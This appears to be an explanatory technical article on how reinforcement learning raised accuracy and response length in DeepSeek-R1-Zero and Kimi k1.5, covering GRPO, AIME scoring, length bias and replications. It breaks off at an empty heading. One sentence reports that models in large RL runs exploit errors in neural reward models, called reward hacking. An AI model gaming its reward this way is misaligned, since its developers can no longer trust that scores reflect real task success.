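# Accuracy and response length during reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5

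## How R1-Zero was trained and how its AIME score rose

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it from a *base model*, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text in web pages and books. A base model can continue almost any document, but it has not been trained to answer questions or follow instructions. Developers usually then train the model to imitate example answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT).

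*Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no example answers. The model produces its own answers, a program or a second model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers had usually done SFT before RL. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied RL directly to the base model, using automatically checked answers. This method is known as R1-Zero-style training.

R1-Zero writes out its reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, before it gives a final answer. *Response length* is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the whole output, including the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero became far more accurate at competition mathematics during RL while its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. In the same month, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported that its model Kimi k1.5 also became more accurate and gave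 longer responses under RL on problems with checkable answers.

### One step of training

The January paper outlined the method but left out most of the settings. Many of them appear in Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the version tied to the team's September 2025 article in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The team added technical details in response to the referees' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

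DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each training step used 32 questions. DeepSeek's reasoning questions cover mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program can check every answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

DeepSeek put each question into a fixed template describing an assistant that first reasons and then answers, with separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. The template deliberately gave no advice on how to reason, so that DeepSeek could see what reasoning the training would produce on its own. The model then wrote 16 responses to each question, or 512 per training step, with a cap of 32,768 tokens per response for most of the run.

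DeepSeek scored the responses with simple rules. In mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In programming, the code had to pass a set of test cases. A separate format reward checked that the reasoning sat between its tags, and the two rewards were added with equal weight. Neither reward assessed the quality of the reasoning, so a bad argument that reached the right answer scored as well as a good one. DeepSeek chose not to score responses with a neural network because its researchers had found that models in large RL runs tend to exploit such a network's errors, a problem known as reward hacking.

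The algorithm that turned these rewards into changes to the model was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a partly written response will turn out. GRPO does without that network. It compares each response with the other responses to the same question, and the result of the comparison is the response's *advantage*:

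A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and std is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 follow the format. The format reward is then the same for every response, so subtracting the mean removes it. The accuracy rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong response gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

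A correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are correct. A single correct response among 16 would get +3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question. This kind of RL therefore depends on questions that the model already solves some of the time.

The format reward matters more when some responses break the format. Suppose a group has 4 correct responses in the right format, 4 wrong ones in the right format, and 8 wrong ones without the tags. If the format reward is also 1 or 0, the totals are 2, 1 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90. The wrong answers in the right format get a positive advantage, so early in a run training can partly reinforce formatting.

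The last part of the step is the update. For each response, the training code computes a ratio ρ: the response's probability under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. GRPO then adjusts the model to increase the average over all responses of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

The first term grows when responses with positive advantages become more likely and when those with negative advantages become less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further once it has passed the limit that ε sets. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β, which DeepSeek set at 0.001, applies a small penalty to that drift. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so over a long run the model could still drift far from its starting point.

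The ratio is needed because DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches for 16 successive updates. By the last update, the current model differed slightly from the one that had generated the responses.

The whole run took 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million responses. It is less clear how often each question was used. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* describes the run as 1.6 passes through the data, which would imply about 208,000 questions, but its table of RL data lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions.

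DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours for the RL run, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $202,000, or about four cents per response. This excludes the cost of training the base model and of the preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

### The AIME score and its two versions

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 2024), a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

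The main measure is *pass@1*, the average share of sampled answers that are correct. For the training curve, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each problem and averaged the results, so a problem that the model gets right in 8 of 16 attempts counts as half correct. *Majority voting* also uses many samples, but grades only the most common final answer to each problem. If 40% of the responses to a problem give the right answer and no wrong answer is as common, the problem counts as 0.4 correct under pass@1 and fully correct under majority voting.

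R1-Zero started at a pass@1 of 15.6%, or about 5 problems out of 30. The January *DeepSeek-R1* reports a final pass@1 of 71.0%, or about 21 problems. Majority voting raised that to 86.7%, or exactly 26 problems. The rise from 15.6% to 71.0% is the fair measure of what training did, because the 86.7% also includes the effect of voting and no majority-vote score is reported for the start of training.

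The revised paper has the same starting score and the same 86.7%, but its final pass@1 is 77.9%, or about 23 problems. Nature Asia's press release also has 77.9%. The 71.0% may have come from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through the run. The other R1-Zero scores in the two versions can help test this explanation.

| Test | January 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
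| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 1444 | rating 1444 |

DeepSeek probably did not rerun the whole set of tests on a later checkpoint, because that checkpoint would be very unlikely to get exactly the same Codeforces rating. It may have rerun only AIME and GPQA, the two tests whose scores changed. Those are also the two for which the revised paper specifies 64 samples per question, compared with 16 or 8 for the mathematics and programming tests below them in the table.

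More samples alone would not explain the gap, because with 16 samples on each of 30 problems, the standard error from sampling is at most about 2 points, and the AIME score changed by 7. The stated temperature and length limit for testing are the same in both versions. Using a different checkpoint for those two tests could explain the gap, especially one from before step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length cap and the score jumped. But neither version gives the training step for the 71.0% score or explains the change, so this is unconfirmed.

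The caption to the revised training curve refers to a vote over 16 samples, while the appendix describes one over 64. The January results table mostly resolves this discrepancy, because it lists the 86.7% under "cons@64", the label for a 64-sample vote. The 16 fits the training curve, for which DeepSeek drew 16 responses per problem. A vote over those 16 may also have solved 26 problems and so scored 86.7%, since the score can change only by whole problems.

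### How much weight the score can bear

With only 30 problems, treated as a sample from all the problems an AIME might contain, the standard error on a score in the seventies could be as large as 8 points. That is far too large for ranking models with similar scores. In the January paper, R1-Zero scored 71.0% and an early version of OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4%, a difference of one problem. But R1-Zero's gain of 55 or 62 points during training, measured on the same 30 problems, is much too large to be explained by the choice of problems.

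DeepSeek also tracked R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 0.90 to 0.95 and stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 0.78 to 0.95, and level 5 from about 0.55 to 0.90. Level 5 gained the most in absolute terms, but it also had the most room to improve. The error rate fell from about 22% to 5% on level 4 and from about 45% to 10% on level 5. These are almost equal proportional reductions of more than three quarters.

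DeepSeek also used AIME as its primary validation set, the test by which it judged its experiments, and it moved on from smaller base models partly because RL on them failed to raise the AIME score. Choices made this way tend to inflate the final score a little, but they could not plausibly explain a 60-point rise.

Contamination is a more serious concern, because a model trained on the test problems may recall answers instead of working them out. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question or reference solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It drew the RL questions only from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek acknowledges that this matching cannot catch paraphrases, so tests released before 2024, which include MATH, may be contaminated. Students took AIME 2024 early that year, but the base model's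 data runs to July 2024, so it could also include reworded solutions to those problems.

The best evidence against memorisation comes from newer problems. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which postdates the base model's data. DeepSeek-R1, a successor trained with both SFT and RL, solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, against 79.8% on AIME 2024. A model that had only memorised the 2024 answers should have scored much lower on AIME 2025.

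The AIME grader reads the final answer from a box that the prompt asks for, and it marks a response wrong if it finds no correct answer there. A base model has not been trained to follow such requests, so some of its failures at the start may have been formatting errors, and some of the early rise in the score may be the model learning where to put its answer. The revised paper's comparison of models leaves the AIME entry for DeepSeek-V3-Base blank, so there is no separate measurement of how well the base model could do with, for instance, a few worked examples in the prompt.

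The MATH results allow a rough estimate of how much formatting errors lowered the starting AIME score, because DeepSeek used the same prompt format and grader for both tests. Accuracy on level 4 of MATH began near 78%, so at least about 78% of those responses had an answer the grader could read. If the same held on AIME, perfect formatting would have raised the starting score from 15.6% to 20% at most, or from about five problems to six. This estimate assumes that the MATH curves start from the untrained base model and that formatting errors are no more common on harder problems. Even if only half of the AIME responses had been readable, the corrected starting score would be about 31%. Formatting could explain the whole rise to 77.9% only if about four in five of the initial responses had been unreadable.

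A stricter comparison uses DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek made from the same base with SFT and RL. It can follow formatting instructions, and it scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, or about 12 problems. R1-Zero solved about 12 more problems than DeepSeek-V3, a smaller difference than the 19 problems it gained during its own training.

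## Why responses grew longer

DeepSeek plots the average length of R1-Zero's responses during training but gives no exact token counts in the text. The average includes both correct and wrong responses to all the training questions, not just mathematics. Accuracy rises along with length, but it is measured on a different set of questions, from AIME.

Response length rose steadily except at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* attributes both jumps to the new cap. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, points out that a response that hits the cap before its final answer scores zero even if its reasoning so far is valid. Until step 8,200, training therefore discouraged any solution that needed more than 32,768 tokens. A fair number of responses were probably already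 hitting the old cap, since raising it had such an immediate effect.

A higher cap on response length can lengthen responses without improving accuracy much. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied R1-Zero-style training to models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For the smaller model, responses were nearly twice as long with a 32,000-token cap as with a 16,000-token cap, but the reward was only marginally higher.

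DeepSeek attributes the overall growth to the model learning to use more "thinking time". Neither of R1-Zero's rewards is based on length, but a longer chain of thought leaves room to check a step, find an error and try another approach. If responses that do this are correct more often, RL makes them more common, and the average length rises. As evidence, DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the responses, and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. If these are raw counts, some of the increase comes from the responses being longer.

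The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls the growth an "intrinsic development" rather than the result of external adjustments. This is accurate for most of the run, but the jump at step 8,200 followed a change that DeepSeek made. Some of the extra text is also probably not useful thinking. Tang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer even on questions their model already answered correctly on the first attempt.

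### Kimi k1.5's curves

Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), plots accuracy and response length on the same tests, which makes its curves easier to interpret than DeepSeek's. To produce them, Moonshot trained an internal model, much smaller than Kimi k1.5, on mathematics problems for about 150 iterations. Accuracy and length rose together, and length rose fastest on the harder tests. Moonshot takes this as a sign that the model learned to write more elaborate solutions to complex problems.

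Unlike R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL. Moonshot first gave it general SFT, then a lighter round on a small set of long reasoning examples that demonstrated planning, checking intermediate steps, reconsidering and exploring alternatives. RL therefore lengthened a kind of reasoning the model had already seen, and we can't tell from Kimi's curves whether RL would have produced it without the examples.

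Moonshot also plotted accuracy against average length for the checkpoints of the smaller model and fitted a straight line to the results on each test. On AIME 2024, the slope is 3.4 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, or about one more of the 30 problems. The slope is 4.2 points on GPQA and 1.4 points on MATH-500, where the model started near 78% and had less room to improve.

Each point on the plot is a different checkpoint, and the checkpoints with longer responses have generally also had more training, so the slope doesn't isolate the effect of 1,000 more tokens on accuracy. The plot would look the same if RL had taught the model to make fewer algebra mistakes and, for some unrelated reason, also made it wordier.

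Moonshot trained a larger and a smaller model on the same data, and the results show that response length explains at most part of a model's accuracy. The larger model was more accurate at first, but the smaller one reached comparable accuracy by writing longer responses. The larger model generally needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy. On AIME, its fitted accuracy rose by 8.1 points per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.9 for the smaller model, over lengths of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Moonshot concludes that a larger model with long responses can reach higher accuracy, but that a smaller model with long responses may be a sensible choice on a limited budget.

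A better test of whether longer responses cause higher accuracy is to change their length deliberately. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded instruction-tuned models directly for longer responses. Responses became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that length alone is not enough to improve accuracy, although padding written to earn a length bonus may be less useful than the text a model writes when only correct answers are rewarded.

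*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared models trained with the same RL setup except for how strongly it discouraged long responses. For many combinations of model and test, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, the best setting scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response. With no length penalty, the model used more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. This comparison is weak evidence, because the difference is less than two problems and 24.7% is the best of several settings. The overall pattern is more convincing, because it appeared in both mathematics and programming and with several kinds of penalty.

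Nohara and colleagues also found that longer reasoning kept making the most common answer to a problem (the majority vote) more accurate, even where the average single response did not improve. It also made individual responses differ from the most common answer more often. Length therefore seems to help, but the benefit does not always show up in pass@1, and a straight line like Moonshot's should not be extended far.

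### A length bias in GRPO

Some of the growth may come from the training algorithm itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. Leaving out the drift penalty, the quantity it maximises is

(1/G) × Σ_i (1/L_i) × Σ_t min(ρ_i,t × A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)

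Here G is the number of responses in the group, L_i is the length of response i in tokens, and ρ_i,t is the probability ratio for token t of response i. Dividing by L_i causes the bias.

For example, a group might contain two correct responses, one 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000, and two wrong responses of the same lengths. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one.

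| Response | Advantage | Weight on each token with division by length | Weight on each token without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +1 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0001 | +1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0001 | −1 |

With the division, each token of the long wrong response gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short wrong one gets, so wrong answers are penalised less per token when they are longer. Each token of the short correct response gets ten times the boost of each token of the long correct one, which favours brevity in correct answers. Without the division, every token in the group gets a weight of the same size.

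The two effects oppose each other, so the net change in length depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that responses get longer when the success rate is low and shorter when it is high. It also calls the bias in GRPO "not very significant", because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance within a step.

Liu and colleagues tested a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation in the advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small base model from Alibaba, on MATH questions with each algorithm. At first, length rose along with reward under both. When the gains in reward slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO but stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, wrong answers were much shorter under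 Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. The bias therefore seems to explain the later growth in this run, but not the early growth.

They also tried Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, after extra pretraining on mathematics. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, much as they had for R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length. A reader who saw only the GRPO curves could easily have concluded that this model, too, was learning to reason at length.

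Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of dividing by length. Dividing by the standard deviation may also affect length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that it made responses grow faster and stay longer on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training only on the penalties for wrong answers reproduced this growth, but training only on the boosts for correct answers did not. Moonshot's results also suggest that penalties matter. Its algorithm learned to produce long reasoning more efficiently than ReST, a method that imitates the best sampled responses and never penalises wrong ones.

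### Whether the bias explains R1-Zero

It is not clear that DeepSeek divided by length when it trained R1-Zero. DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and both Liu and colleagues and Nohara and colleagues describe that original version as dividing by length. But the January and revised versions of *DeepSeek-R1* both print an objective that uses the probability of the whole response, without dividing by length or averaging over tokens. Taken literally, that objective does not reduce the penalty for a wrong answer when the answer is longer.

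However, the printed formula may be shorthand for a token-by-token calculation, which would be more practical. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small changes would compound into large swings over thousands of tokens. Both versions also cite the 2024 paper for the algorithm, but these points don't settle the question.

Kimi k1.5 is better evidence that responses can grow without this bias. Moonshot's published gradient multiplies the log-probability of the whole response by its reward minus the group's average reward, and adds a term that limits how much the model changes. It does not divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards, and Kimi's responses still grew. However, code does not always match the published formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO),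 the older algorithm, and all five divided by response length although PPO's formula does not.

Tang and colleagues got the opposite result from Liu and colleagues. On their 104-billion-parameter model, dividing by length kept response length flat, and summing over all tokens made responses longer. They argue that without the division, a long correct response has more influence on the update than a short correct one. The table above shows this too. When the weights in the last column are summed over all tokens, the long correct response gets ten times the total of the short one. The long wrong response also gets ten times the total penalty, so the net effect again depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Differences in the models, the success rates or the rest of the algorithm could explain the conflict, but neither experiment separates these factors.

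The formula is biased, but the effect of the bias varies too much between runs to explain R1-Zero's growth in response length by itself. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, correcting the formula removed the growth that continued after reward had levelled off, but not the earlier growth. R1-Zero's accuracy was still improving late in its run, so at least some of its growth looks more like that earlier growth.

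The choice of algorithm could have affected response length in another way. PPO usually penalises the model for drifting from its reference copy by subtracting a small amount of reward at every token. At the same drift per token, the total penalty for a response of 10,000 tokens is ten times that for one of 1,000. GRPO instead puts the drift penalty directly into the objective. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO's version may implicitly penalise long responses and so stop them from growing. If so, using GRPO removed an obstacle to longer responses. DeepSeek's comparison of the two algorithms covers performance on MATH and does not test this explanation.

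### How Moonshot controlled length

Moonshot saw the growth partly as a problem. Longer responses came with better performance, but they made training and use more expensive, and people often dislike "overthinking". It therefore added a length reward, which compares each response with the shortest and longest responses to the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives λ. A wrong response receives λ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. If all the responses are the same length, the length reward is zero. For a group whose lengths run from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the values are:

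| Length | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | +0.5 | 0 |
| 6,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A short wrong answer earns no bonus, so the model gains nothing by giving up quickly. Moonshot multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. With a weight of 1, a correct response of 10,000 tokens would total 0.5 and a wrong one of 2,000 tokens would total 0, so correctness would still matter more than brevity. The length reward depends on the range of lengths in each group, so the pressure to be shorter persists even as responses shrink. In a group whose lengths run from 500 to 600 tokens, a correct response of 600 tokens would lose as much as the 10,000-token response in the table.

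Moonshot found in preliminary experiments that the length penalty could slow early training, so it began RL without the penalty and later applied it at a constant strength for the rest of the run. The formula suggests one reason for the slowdown. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, which lowers the reward for the longest ones. The model then learns only to write less from that problem. This probably happens more often early in training, when the model solves fewer problems.

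Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi k1.5 to give short responses. After ordinary RL, it picked a checkpoint that balanced accuracy and length well, then ran a second phase of RL with the length penalty and a much lower cap on response length. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens per response. The long-response version scored 77.5%, a difference of about five problems out of 30. Since the short version kept most of the accuracy, the result suggests that a model can learn from long responses during training and still do well with much shorter ones afterwards.

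Accuracy can also improve during RL while responses stop growing or get shorter. *IterSynth* (2026) describes training an agent that searches for information over several rounds. Its average response grew from about 1,425 tokens to between 1,560 and 1,580 by around step 45, then stayed flat while accuracy kept improving. The number of rounds fell later in training, so the agent was not compensating by searching for more rounds. In the visual reasoning experiments, RL without a length bonus improved accuracy even as responses became much shorter early in training. Those models had already been through instruction training, and their responses may initially have contained more unnecessary text than a base model's.

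## What other groups reproduced, and what the base model already did

DeepSeek's best-known evidence that R1-Zero learned to reconsider its own work is a single example, which the company calls an "aha moment". While solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version of the model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation in x. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started the problem again.

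The fourth-degree equation in the example is correct, and DeepSeek left out the text between it and the pause, so a reader can't tell what mistake, if any, the model had noticed. The printed part of the second attempt begins with the same squaring step as the first.

The fivefold to sevenfold rise in reflective words, mentioned earlier, is broader evidence because it covers the whole run. Three people proposed the words, and DeepSeek merged their suggestions into a list of ten. The list includes "but" and "however", which are common in text with no self-correction. "Wait" is better evidence of self-correction. According to the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, it was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning particular forms of reflection at particular stages. But the higher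 length cap from step 8,200 may account for some of the late rise.

### Self-correction before any RL

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already showed self-reflection. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 MATH questions, then identified self-reflection by combining a search for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" with classification by a second language model. The base model already produced a fair number of self-corrections. In a response to a question about Pascal's triangle, for instance, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

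R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, then compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This is fairly weak evidence that reflection is useless, because R1-Zero solves almost all MATH problems, which leaves little room for a difference in accuracy on many questions, and the model may reflect most when an attempt is already going badly.

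In the same comparison, correct responses averaged about 620 characters for the base model and 4,970 for R1-Zero, and incorrect ones averaged about 1,040 and 8,210, an increase of roughly eightfold in both cases. If DeepSeek's figures for reflective words are raw counts, and responses to its training questions grew by a similar factor, then those words became no more common per line of text. Longer responses don't explain the rise in "wait" as well, because the word was almost absent at first.

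DeepSeek acknowledges in the revised paper that some web pages in the base model's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining. The answers cannot have come from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because the pretraining data ends in July 2024 and OpenAI released o1 that September. They could still have taught the base model to write out solutions step by step.

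DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before o1. After about 10,000 steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore raise accuracy substantially without any o1 text in pretraining.

The base model could already correct itself before reinforcement learning. During training, R1-Zero did so more often, and late in the run the word "wait" became common in its responses.

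### Small replications

Other groups began testing the pattern on small models within about a week. In *TinyZero*, a January 2025 project, Jiayi Pan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on multiplication and the number puzzle Countdown. They report that the model developed self-verification and search on its own, and that anyone can see this for less than $30. Liu and colleagues list the project among those in which responses grew longer. Countdown suits this style of reasoning unusually well, since the model can check each attempt with simple arithmetic and try another combination if the result misses the target.

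In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A program generates the puzzles, so they could set the difficulty exactly and check every answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters. Average accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.89. On eight-character puzzles, which were not in the training data, it rose from 0.01 to 0.67. Response length grew almost linearly over the first 1,000 steps, from about 500 to 2,000 tokens.

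The main run started from an instruction-tuned model, so it was not strictly R1-Zero-style training, but the base version of the model gave nearly identical accuracy and length curves.

Xie and colleagues found no sudden "aha moment". Some self-reflection was present by step 10, and words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more common. Responses containing "verify" scored higher than those without it, but responses containing "recheck" scored lower, perhaps because the model wrote it when it was unsure. DeepSeek counted such words together, so its count doesn't show this difference.

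In the broadest test, *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to ten base models from several families. Each run used about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy improved in all ten models, and response length grew clearly in nine.

Longer responses did not always accompany better reasoning, though. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify behaviours such as verification and backtracking, because they found that keywords track these behaviours poorly. They saw three quite different patterns:

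- In Mistral-Small-24B, a model from the French company Mistral, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. Its average accuracy over six tests rose from 27.6% to 49.6%.
- Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already showed these behaviours at the start, and the rates barely changed. Accuracy still improved, and responses grew slowly.
- Mistral-7B's responses often ran into the length limit and contained gibberish in a mixture of languages. Its average accuracy nevertheless rose from 5.3% to 18.6%.

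The Mistral-Small-24B result is the best evidence that RL can do more than make an existing behaviour somewhat more common. The base model probably produced a few self-corrections, since RL can reinforce only what the model samples. But self-correcting half the time, up from almost never, is a new behaviour for most practical purposes. The conclusion about R1-Zero depends on its base model, so it does not apply to every model.

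Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only model whose responses did not grow notably. In an earlier blog post, Zeng and colleagues had reported that long reasoning and self-reflection emerged in this model after RL on 8,000 MATH examples. They reported an AIME score of 33.3%, or 10 of the 30 problems. It is easy to read too much into such a score, because in the later experiments the model scored 40.0% on AIME in a single run but averaged 24.0% over 32 runs.

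### Why Qwen2.5 is a special case

Most early replications used Qwen2.5 models, which are unusual among base models. Liu and colleagues found that these models always answered when given only a question, with no template. A model trained only to continue documents should often fail to do this. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the models they tested. Alibaba has said that it included question-and-answer data from chat models in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba joined the questions and answers into single texts, which would make the "base" models resemble models that have already had SFT.

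The measured gain from RL depends heavily on which starting score is used. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% over five mathematics tests without a template and 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. After RL, runs with different templates all reached about 40%, provided that the training questions were suitable. A researcher who used DeepSeek's template would see a gain of about 32 points, but only about 7 of those points go beyond what the model could do before training. The rest is recovery from an unfamiliar prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the template lowered the starting average from 38.2% to 0.0%.

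The choice of training questions mattered little when the template suited the model. With Alibaba's template, RL on simple grade-school problems nearly doubled the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on much harder tests. The model is unlikely to have learned competition mathematics from those problems, so the training probably reinforced methods it already had.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random. The model's MATH-500 accuracy still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when the rewards depended on correctness. Spurious rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama. An accuracy gain on a Qwen2.5 model is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the model learned from the correctness of its answers.

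Liu and colleagues found that RL raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After extra pretraining on mathematical web text, RL raised it from 6.0% to 14.8%. After further pretraining on questions joined to their answers, RL raised it from close to zero to 20.7%. The gain from RL seems to depend heavily on the text the model has already seen, even when that text does little for its score before RL.

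### Two large open reproductions

DeepSeek set a benchmark for larger replications when it applied its R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that anyone can download. Two groups then tried to match the result from the same base model, and released their code and data. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO, the older alternative to GRPO, and *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a modified GRPO.

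| | DeepSeek's Qwen-32B run | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO | Modified GRPO |
| Training steps | More than 10,000 | 1,200 | About half of DeepSeek's |
| Responses per step | 512 | 8,192 | 512 |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 47.0% | 48.1% | 50% |
| Response length | No curve published | Rose, with fluctuations | Rose, with stalls and declines |

The three scores are within one AIME problem of each other, so the runs effectively tied. The accuracy result clearly reproduces.

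The differences in training steps are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's steps, but each of their steps used 16 times as many responses. Their full run therefore used about 9.8 million responses, compared with just over 5 million for DeepSeek. DAPO's reduction in steps is more meaningful because its steps were the same size as DeepSeek's, although it also generated responses that it then discarded.

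Hu and colleagues used almost no special techniques. They rewarded only correct answers and removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out both PPO's and GRPO's versions of this penalty gave the best accuracy and growth in length. This result fits DeepSeek's suggestion that PPO's version can limit response length, but also suggests GRPO's version can do the same.

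Hu and colleagues also gave the reward its full weight regardless of how many tokens came before it. PPO often discounts later rewards, which reduces the credit that early tokens in a long response receive for a correct answer. When Hu and colleagues applied a discount, responses became shorter and accuracy improved little.

Hu and colleagues' length curves were less smooth than R1-Zero's. For their 32-billion-parameter model, length fluctuated while reward kept rising. In another analysis, reward and length both began rising faster around step 680, and they saw more pronounced reflection in the responses after that point. This is closer to DeepSeek's account than the gradual change in the logic puzzles was, but they had not yet identified the cause. Some of the length growth could also come from their code, which divides by response length and so has the bias described earlier.

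### What DAPO needed to change

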